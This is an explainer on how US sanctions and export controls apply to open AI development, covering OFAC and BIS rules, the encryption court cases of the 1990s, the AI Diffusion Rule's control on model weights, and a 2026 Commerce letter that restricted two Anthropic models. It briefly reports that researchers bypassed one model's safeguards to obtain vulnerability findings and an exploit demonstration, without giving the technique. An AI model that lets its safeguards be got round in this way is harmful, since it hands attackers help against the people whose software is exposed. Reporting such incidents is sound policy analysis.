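# Sanctions, Export Controls and Open AI Development

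## What are sanctions and export controls, and where do they meet open AI development?

Sanctions and export controls are legal tools governments use to deny money, services or technology to foreign countries, organisations and people. Sanctions ban dealings with a named party or a whole country, whatever is being exchanged. Export controls require a licence to send particular goods, software or technology abroad, or to give them to a foreign person. In open AI development, developers publish a model's trained parameters, and sometimes its code and training data, for anyone to download, and many projects accept work from strangers. A company that posts a model online may therefore be supplying a university in Tehran or a laboratory in Beijing without knowing it.

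US law matters even to developers elsewhere, because GitHub and Hugging Face, where many of them share code and models, are American companies. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian and "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The State Department runs a separate system for weapons.

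Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, distinguishes sanctions, which concern the parties to a transaction, from dual-use controls, which concern the item. This is roughly right, but BIS also considers who will receive an item and what they will do with it, and this overlap tends to make people confuse the two regimes.

### Sanctions: who is on the other side

OFAC's main instrument is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. A listing freezes any property the person or company has within US jurisdiction, and US persons may not deal with them unless OFAC permits it. OFAC gives permission through a general licence, which covers anyone whose activity fits its terms, or a specific licence, which covers a single applicant. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counts nearly one thousand Iran-related additions to the list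 in 2025, including ships and aircraft.

The term "US person" covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone physically in the United States, and US-incorporated companies with their foreign branches, according to a note by the Treasury, Commerce and Justice departments that NYU republished. A volunteer in Berlin with an American passport is a US person, and so is an Iranian student in Boston. In its copy of the same note, BIS warns that foreigners outside the country may not cause a US person to break sanctions, even unwittingly.

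The bans also cover dealings that don't involve money. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects, publishes a guide for programmers called *About OFAC Sanctions*. The guide says that sanctions often cover almost every interaction with a target, including those in open-source communities. Many OFAC restrictions apply even when the software is public.

The SDN List does not include everyone who is blocked. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, directly or through other companies. If one listed businessman owns 30 percent of a start-up and another owns 20 percent, the start-up is blocked even if it appears on no list. Arnold & Porter's *A Tale of Two Sanctions Programs* (2026) notes that many of the parties in a batch of Iran designations from August 2026 were holding and front companies, and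 that list screening alone may miss the firms they own. The governments of embargoed countries are also absent from the list, as the Linux Foundation notes, and so are some companies that sanctioned governments own or control. A platform that has only a username and an email address for each user has little chance of tracing these connections.

OFAC applies strict liability to civil violations, so it can fine a US person who neither knew nor had reason to know that a dealing was unlawful. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, adds that OFAC in practice weighs aggravating and mitigating circumstances when deciding how to respond, and that criminal cases usually require proof of a wilful or knowing violation. The criminal maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Sanctions and Export Controls Can Be Enforced Against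 Foreign Companies*. A platform with millions of free accounts therefore has a fairly plain incentive to refuse users when in doubt, since turning away a lawful user costs it almost nothing and serving an unlawful one may bring a fine.

#### Countries under embargo

A few territories are under comprehensive sanctions, usually called embargoes, which prohibit nearly all dealings. Under an embargo, a person's location matters as much as their name. Gibson Dunn listed Cuba, Iran, North Korea and certain Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine in February 2026. The Cuban and Iranian programmes were both active that November, when OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explained what US persons could still do at Cuban ports and its *Iran Designations; Issuance of Cuba Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) announced new Iranian listings. Neither Russia as a whole nor China is under an embargo, though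 many Russian and Chinese companies are on at least one list.

Syria used to be grouped with the embargoed countries, and older compliance guides still list it there. In June 2025 President Trump replaced the country-wide sanctions with sanctions on listed persons, and more than 500 Syria-related parties came off the blocked list. On August 24, 2026, the State Department also withdrew Syria's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism. The relief has mainly affected sanctions rather than export controls. Gibson Dunn reported in February 2026 that BIS still had its own trade embargo on Syria under the EAR, although since September 2025 an exception had covered purely civilian items going to most users. By then, OFAC's rules allowed a US company to deal with an ordinary Syrian programmer, but the company still had to check whether it could send that programmer a particular piece of unpublished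 software.

On the same August day, OFAC tightened sanctions on Iran. It named technology as one of five Iranian sectors exposed to secondary sanctions, which cut foreign companies off from the US financial system even if they have no American connection. Arnold & Porter report that it also suspended general licences for academic exchanges and conference-related services, giving people until September 8 to wind down existing activities. Fenwick's *Recent Sanctions and Export Controls Updates for Sudan, Syria, and Iran* adds that Sudan faces proposed new restrictions nearly a decade after the United States lifted its comprehensive sanctions there. Because sanctions change, an open project that writes a list of banned countries into its code will eventually enforce an outdated list.

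### Export controls: what goes where, to whom and for what use

Under the EAR, the first step is to classify the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). For example, 3A090 covers certain advanced chips. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, while a D in that position would mean software and an E technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the ECCN and the destination. Ordinary civilian goods and software that match no entry are classed as EAR99, and exporters can send most of them to most countries without a licence. Most published software and technology is outside the EAR altogether, under what lawyers call the publication exclusion.

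Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on who receives it. BIS first published its Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing now also include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee chaired by Commerce, with State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to list. Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. BIS's *Entity List* gives the example of an EAR99 item that could otherwise go to a country without a licence but needs one if the recipient's entry covers "all items subject to the EAR".

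An American may buy from a company on the Entity List, pay it, or use its published code, provided nothing subject to the EAR goes back to the company without a licence. The Entity List does not block anyone, and OFAC's bans apply only if OFAC has separately sanctioned the company. It is easy to confuse the Entity List with OFAC's sanctions lists, and open projects that do so shut out contributors they may legally work with.

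The lists also differ on subsidiaries. As of December 2026, a subsidiary of an SDN inherits its parent's restrictions through ownership alone, but a subsidiary of an Entity List company does not. In September 2025 BIS adopted its own 50 percent rule, the Affiliates Rule, which would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continued the suspension until January 10, 2027.

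#### Deemed exports

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. For individuals, "foreign person" broadly means someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a release includes letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, and exchanging it with them in speech or writing.

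If an American laboratory hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa, showing her controlled, unpublished source code counts as exporting it to China, and the laboratory needs a licence if sending the code there would need one. If she had since become a Canadian citizen, it would count as an export to Canada instead. The definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, the compiled form that a computer executes, so letting her run the finished program in the office doesn't count as one.

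#### Is-informed letters

BIS usually acts through published rules and lists, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that a specified export now requires a licence. These letters are confidential, and BIS need not ask for public comment before sending one.

The best-known example concerns closed AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company complained in a statement that the directive did not specify the national security concern (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models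 offline*, 2026). On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos requirement. The government dropped the restrictions four days later (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Lawyers doubted the legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce justified a requirement covering every foreign person partly by citing a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce also treated remote access to a model as an export, although three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had led the industry to believe that using software over the internet was not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether such access is a deemed export, because a user who types a question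 and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has released to them. The essay suggests Commerce would likely reply that distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, could let a rival extract much of what the model can do. It finds this argument weak because people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, and BIS does not treat handing over object code as a deemed export.

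The restrictions ended within three weeks, apparently before any court had settled the question, although a customer with employees in Canada had sued on June 23. Still, one private letter had been enough to cut off every user in the world from two models. This was possible only because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled.

### What an open AI project consists of

An open-weight model is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the architecture is the design that specifies how those numbers fit together. Someone who has both can run the model on their own machines without anything more from the developer.

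Developers usually release code with the weights, for running the model, adapting it and occasionally training it from scratch. They publish training data least often. A published dataset may contain text, images or recordings from thousands of sources, and other groups may clean, translate and republish it.

Contributors improve all this, some as employees and many as volunteers. Typically, a contributor proposes a change to the code, and a maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes, reads it, asks for corrections and eventually merges or rejects it. The contributor provides code and gets advice in return, and a sanctions lawyer may see that advice as a service.

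Hosting platforms store the files, keep the user accounts and deliver the downloads, and some also sell computing time or private storage. Foundations hold trademarks, domain names, servers, bank accounts and employment contracts, which a loose group of volunteers cannot easily hold for itself. The Linux Foundation, for instance, is the parent of the PyTorch Foundation, home of PyTorch, one of the main software frameworks for building AI models. The law is easiest to enforce against platforms and foundations, since they have legal addresses and money to lose. If an American company hosts a model, a US person is involved in the download even when the developer is in Hangzhou and the user is in Havana.

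The table below sets common activities against the question that a US participant would have to answer under each regime.

| Activity | Sanctions (OFAC) | Export controls (BIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading a model | Does the download come with a dealing with a blocked person or an embargoed country, such as a paid licence or a support contract? | Is the file subject to the EAR, and if so, to which country and user is it going? |
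| Uploading a model or code | Is the uploader supplying a blocked person or someone in an embargoed country? | Is the uploader publishing the file to everyone, or sending it to chosen recipients abroad? |
| Hosting | Who holds the account, who owns that company, and where is the user? | Does the platform pass unpublished controlled files to a destination or user that needs a licence? |
| Reviewing a contribution | Is the contributor blocked, acting for a blocked company or living under an embargo, and is the review a service to them? | Do the reviewer's comments release unpublished controlled technology or source code to a foreign person? |
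| Paying | Who ends up with the money? | Does the payment finance an export that the payer knows to be unlawful? |
| Employing | Is the employee a blocked person, or resident in an embargoed country? | Will the job expose a foreign person to controlled technology or source code, and what is their most recent citizenship or permanent residency? |

Sanctions and export controls can treat the same exchange differently. If an engineer at a Chinese company on the Entity List, but not on the SDN List, sends a correction to a public AI project in California, OFAC's sanctions don't prohibit the exchange. BIS's export controls don't either, as long as the maintainer's replies contain nothing that is both controlled and unpublished. If a student in Iran sends the same correction, export controls are again unlikely to matter because the code is just as public, but under the sanctions the maintainer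 has to consider whether reviewing the work is a service to someone in an embargoed country. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials may protect the exchange of the finished code, but it is less certain to protect the maintainer's help in improving it.

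## How did published software come to be free of most export controls?

By the late 1990s the EAR already did not restrict most published software. The main exception was encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department controlled it as a weapon until 1996, and the Commerce Department then required a licence to post it online. Three Americans sued over these controls. None won a final judgment against the government, but by 2000 it had dropped most of the restrictions they objected to.

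### Encryption as a munition

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President draw up a Munitions List of "defense articles", which nobody may export without the State Department's permission. In the early 1990s the list covered tanks, body armour, radar and software that could keep information secret. The deputy director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, stated in court papers that the spread of cryptographic products would help foreign intelligence targets hide information from the United States.

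In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier containing the source code of several ciphers. The department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same source code, which the department classified as a defense article. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), his web page on the dispute, Karn mocked the distinction because foreigners could type in the code from the book.

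Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the Act barred judges from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List. Judge Charles Richey could still consider Karn's constitutional claims. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code, then applied a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. Under this test, a restriction that isn't aimed at the ideas expressed can stand if the government has the constitutional power to impose it, it serves an important interest, and it burdens speech no more than necessary.

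Richey found that officials were concerned with what the diskette could do, not the ideas it contained. Karn objected that the same ciphers were already available abroad, so the control protected nothing. Richey called this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to review it. He also thought it rational to control the diskette but not the book, since Karn had conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use. Karn therefore lost even though Richey had assumed for the sake of argument that code was speech.

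### Bernstein and the move to the Commerce Department

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper and two C programs, and later in English instructions that followed the programs almost line by line. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of these, and he sued in February 1995. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel's ruling of April 1996 was the first to treat source code as speech under the First Amendment. In December 1996 she held that the State Department's licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

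By then Clinton had moved non-military encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's, through *Executive Order 13026* (1996) and an accompanying memorandum on November 15, 1996. The White House (1996) said it did so because civilians increasingly used encryption to protect private data and because the market for it was important to the US economy. Clinton also provided that encryption would return to the Munitions List, where the law allowed, if a future export statute could not maintain adequate controls.

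The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that later became BIS, carried out the transfer with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Exporters now dealt with a different agency, but the Justice Department later wrote in *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, its 2002 brief against Bernstein, that the new regulations had "maintained largely the same export licensing policy". Encryption software was classified as ECCN 5D002 and needed a licence for export to every country except Canada. Posting it on the internet counted as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. Printed source code remained exempt, even though the same code on a disk was controlled, but the bureau reserved the right to restrict printed code that people could easily scan.

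Bernstein amended his complaint to attack the new rules. In August 1997 Patel found them unconstitutional too, partly because they singled out encryption software. Her order against enforcement did not take effect while the government appealed. On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her, two to one, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*.

The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can direct a machine without telling the user anything. The majority answered that people write source code to be read, and that a computer can't use it until another program has translated it into object code. They also thought the argument would apply too broadly, since computers would soon obey spoken commands and this should not give officials the power to license speech.

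The judges' main objection was to the licensing procedure. The Supreme Court had accepted licensing of speech only if officials must decide within a short fixed time, a court can promptly review the decision, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules set a limit of 90 days, but it did not apply once officials referred an application to the President. Applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court. Officials could refuse whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, and the rules gave them no more specific guidance. On this reasoning, the government could perhaps have kept licensing source code if it had added firm deadlines and judicial review.

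The judges stressed that their decision was narrow and wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive. Judge Bright, one of the two judges in the majority, joined the opinion because programmers use source code to communicate, but he accepted that code also controls computers, a function the First Amendment does not protect. He suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) granted the request and withdrew the May opinion.

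### Junger's website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify his material, and the department replied that ECCN 5D002 covered four of his five programs. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a licence, but he would need one to export an electronic copy containing the controlled code.

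A district judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that what source code does outweighs what it expresses. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* on April 4, 2000. The court noted that few people can read a musical score, yet musicians communicate with it, and programmers do the same with source code. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas.

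This did not give Junger the right to post anything. The judges said that what code can do is still relevant when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. They used much the same test as Richey had in Karn's case, but Richey had declined to examine the harm the government feared, while the Sixth Circuit required the government to show that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it in a "direct and material way". The court found that the evidence did not settle that question, and it sent the case back because the rules had changed again in the meantime.

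### The rule of January 2000

On January 14, 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) freed public encryption source code from the licence requirement. The bureau said this was partly to take account of "open source" software development. Programmers could now post the code without review if they e-mailed the bureau the web address or a copy by the time of posting. People who later used the code did not have to send their own notice. The rules were simplest for code that could be built into commercial products without royalties, but public code that carried such royalties could also be published with notice.

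The bureau also took into account that open projects can't tell who downloads their code. Restrictions remained on seven countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, but posting code publicly would not by itself count as knowledge of a forbidden export, and publishers did not have to screen downloads. Sending the code directly to someone in Tehran was still restricted. Publishers could also give technical help to foreigners working with the code, which mattered to projects that relied on e-mailed questions and corrections.

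Legally, the code was still subject to the EAR and was exported under a licence exception. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reports that Bernstein's lawyers also objected to the notice, writing to the government that month that it was unconstitutional to require notice for code published electronically but not for code on paper. BIS later treated public encryption source code as outside the EAR once the publisher had sent the notice. In March 2021 it dropped the notice requirement, except for code that uses "non-standard" cryptography, which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods.

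### Did a court settle the matter?

A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in Bernstein's case that source code was protected speech and that the export regulations were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew the opinion in September 1999, less than five months later. People nevertheless often say that the courts established a right to publish code. *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a page by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group whose lawyers helped represent Bernstein, states that the Ninth Circuit ruled this way. Karn wrote in June 2000 that two appeal courts now held source code to be protected, but one of the two was the Ninth Circuit, which had already withdrawn its opinion.

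All three cases ended without a ruling on whether the government could enforce the new rules. In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) back to the lower court in an unpublished decision that lawyers may not cite as precedent. After the 2000 rule allowed Karn to export his diskette, he let the case lapse as moot. Junger settled, and explained in a comment that LinuxSecurity republished in *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* that he had not wanted to risk his victory in the Sixth Circuit, although he still thought the new regulations were constitutionally questionable.

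Bernstein continued his challenge. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer said the government would not use the rules to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research, and in 2003 Patel dismissed the case. Accounts differ on the date and the ground. The Clearinghouse says she dismissed it in July for lack of standing. McCullagh reported the dismissal in October, and Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, gives the ground as ripeness, meaning the dispute was not yet ready for a court. Under any of these accounts, she did not decide whether the amended rules were constitutional. McCullagh reported that Bernstein could return to court if enforcement became a serious threat.

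*Junger* is therefore the main appeals court ruling still standing from the three cases. It binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. It concerns source code, so it doesn't settle the status of object code, let alone model weights. It establishes only that the First Amendment applies, so a court must still weigh the government's reasons for the controls.

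It is harder to say why the government gave way. McCullagh wrote that the three lawsuits had been credited with forcing it to retreat, and Junger thought officials habitually promised not to enforce a rule in order to get a challenge dismissed. The Justice Department denied that the 1996 transfer was a response to the courts, and pointed out that the President had announced it three weeks before Patel ruled against the State Department's regulations. But she had already held in April 1996 that source code was speech.

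There were also commercial reasons to relax the controls. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a 2026 column for the Washington think tank CSIS, former under secretary of commerce for export administration William Reinsch lists encryption among the technologies where strict American controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere. By the late 1990s Karn's ciphers had been on foreign websites for years. The lawsuits probably made the controls harder to defend, and the government also had less and less to gain from defending them.

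### What counts as "published" today

Programmers who publish code now rely mainly on two provisions of the EAR. One of them, section 734.3(b)(3), excludes published information and software from the regulations, along with the results of fundamental research, ordinary university teaching and the contents of patents. In *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advises exporters to check for exclusions first, because someone whose item and activity both fall outside the EAR has no obligations under it and doesn't need to work out an ECCN or a destination. The activity has to be checked as well as the item because BIS also restricts some kinds of help that Americans may give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, whether or not the item itself is controlled.

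Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The definition introduces its five examples with "such as", so other ways of publishing may count too.

| Route to publication | What it could look like in practice |
|---|---|
| A subscription open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the material | A paid technical journal |
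| A library or other collection open to the public | A thesis on a university library's open shelves |
| Unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show generally accessible to the interested public | Code handed out at a workshop that anyone may register for |
| Unlimited distribution in any form, including posting on a publicly available website | A public code repository |
| Submission to co-authors, editors, reviewers, fundamental researchers or organisers of open gatherings, with the intention of publishing if accepted | A dataset sent to a foreign reviewer with a manuscript |

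Open projects use the fourth route most. The publisher doesn't have to register, notify BIS or find out who downloads the file. Ordinary code is no longer subject to the EAR once it is published, so someone in Beijing can copy it from a public repository without an EAR licence.

Software becomes published when the public can get it. A plan to release it is generally not enough, except for the submissions in the table's last row. If a company e-mails controlled source code to a customer in China on Monday and posts it for everyone on Friday, the Monday e-mail was an export of unpublished software. The exclusion also covers only what the company posted, so an unreleased fix on a private server remains subject to the EAR.

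The meaning of "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" is less clear. Ordinary copyright can hardly count as such a restriction, because most subscription journals are under copyright and the section names subscriptions as a form of publication. Charging money doesn't disqualify information either, because the current text allows for people who "purchase" it. An older version, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published information and software*, required general distribution to be free or priced at no more than the cost of reproduction and distribution. BIS rewrote the definition in 2016, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*.

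Software shared under a confidentiality agreement plainly fails the test, since the recipient may not pass it on. A site that approves each user separately is also a poor fit for "unlimited distribution". *Publicly Available Information*, Stony Brook University's guide for its researchers, accordingly refers to unrestricted public websites and to the absence of limits on further distribution. Common open-source licences seem safe because they let anyone redistribute the code, even if they require users to credit the author or share their changes. A licence that lets anyone download a file but forbids them to share it is more doubtful, and the section's wording doesn't settle the question.

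Publishing a file without someone else's permission does not necessarily make it subject to the EAR. Official answers printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) addressed the case of a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. The requirement did not make the paper subject to the EAR, because BIS's test was whether the work was public. BIS left any breach to the Energy Department, and the scientist could face penalties under other laws.

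### The two exceptions

BIS has made two exceptions to the publication exclusion, both for items that used to be on the Munitions List. Section 734.7(b) keeps published encryption software under ECCN 5D002 subject to the EAR, unless it is public object code whose source code meets the conditions in section 742.15(b). Section 742.15(b) also removes the public source code itself from the EAR. As a result, most open encryption projects are now treated like other published software. Because BIS has kept the exception, however, it could tighten the conditions without creating a new control.

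The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) had only the encryption exception. BIS added the other, section 734.7(c), in January 2020, as control over the export of many firearms moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It covers software and technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames and receivers, the main bodies that hold the working parts. If someone posts such software or technology on the internet as a file ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, it remains subject to the EAR. BIS can still require a licence even though anyone in the world may be able to download the file.

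The wording is narrow enough to exclude printed manuals and ordinary descriptions of how a gun works. As with Karn's book and diskette, the same knowledge can be exempt from controls on paper but controlled in a form that a machine can use directly.

Both exceptions came about through regulations, without a new law from Congress. Congress has since given BIS plenty of room to write more exceptions. Cremean notes that ECRA's drafters kept the statute broad so that agencies could interpret it expansively. As of August 2026, section 734.7 contained no exception for AI. If BIS wanted to control some kind of published AI file, it could try to add a paragraph (d). The publisher would then have to raise the constitutional argument that no court finally decided in the Karn, Bernstein and Junger cases.

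## Do export controls cover model weights?

The EAR have contained a control on model weights since January 2025, but two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The control applies only to very large models whose weights have not been published, so a developer who posts weights for anyone to download and pass on needs no export licence. The law is less clear about developers who check each user's identity, forbid users from sharing the files, or send weights to chosen partners before release.

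### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the "parameters", or weights, of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (individual calculations). The count includes later fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing the data.

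Under the rule, sending such weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally refuse one, except for 18 favoured destinations such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could receive weights without a licence if they met the rule's security conditions. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on advanced chips made with US technology.

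BIS chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are hard to guard. Developers often publish the architecture and supporting code, and rivals can work out much of the rest. But without trained weights, a model produces meaningless output, and training new ones takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. BIS defended its presumption of denial by arguing that anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, so a terrorist group that obtained them once might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

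BIS used the 10²⁶ threshold as a proxy for capability because models generally improve with more computation. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

#### The exclusion for open weights

A note to 4E091 excludes the parameters of any model that someone has "published", as section 734.7(a) defines the term. BIS made this exclusion because it knew of no open-weight model trained past the threshold and judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now". Small research groups could use open weights to study safety, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could test the models for themselves.

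The exclusion of open weights doesn't mean that BIS considered them safer in themselves. An equally capable open model would pose all the risks BIS feared from a stolen closed model, from the day of its release. The exclusion depended largely on open models being less capable than closed ones, and in 2026 they still were. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that July. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. Woodward and Rogoyski nevertheless think the gap is narrowing.

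The note also exempts some versions of published models that have been trained further in private. Such a version stays outside 4E091 if the extra training uses no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever is higher. For example, if matching the best published model would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit is 5 × 10²⁵.

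A second note excludes closed models that are weaker than the best open one. If matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ is not controlled, even though it exceeds the basic threshold. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free. Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it, with technical advice from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department.

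The threshold for closed models would thus have risen whenever someone published a stronger open one. Even a release by a Chinese company could have loosened US controls on closed American models. An American laboratory with a model above the threshold could also have published the weights to the whole world without a licence, but it would have needed one to send them to a single partner in India, and BIS would have presumed against granting it.

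#### Is the rule still in force?

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers only to a policy of not enforcing it.

Mayer Brown's description is the accurate one, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Commerce had issued two versions of its press release, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. It later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. A draft replacement went to the White House budget office in February 2026, but Commerce still had not repealed the rule when GAO issued its decision that May. GAO concluded that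 the rule remained legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

As of December 2026, 4E091 appears to be a valid control that the government has chosen not to enforce. A company exporting closed weights can probably rely on that for now, though Commerce could resume enforcement without writing a new control. The rule's status doesn't affect published weights, because 4E091 never covered them.

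### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

When Commerce did restrict an AI model, it used an is-informed letter instead of 4E091. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

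Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, and the worldwide shutdown followed that night.

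The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It later reported that every other model it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those tests were sound, the order denied foreigners very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

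In a June 18 letter, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Five days later Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government to have the directive set aside. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and IEEPA. It also invoked IEEPA's informational materials exemption.

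Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he now considered the safeguards appropriate and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. It did not extend to Fable 5, so the version with the stronger safeguards remained unavailable to everyone for a few more days.

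On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by them, as quoted by Miller. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government early access to future models and prompt warning of serious flaws in their safeguards. Users regained access to both models on July 1.

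Legion then dropped its suit. One of its lawyers said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge had ruled on that question. As with Karn's diskette, the government lifted the restriction, which left the lawsuit without a purpose.

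### Is using a hosted model an export?

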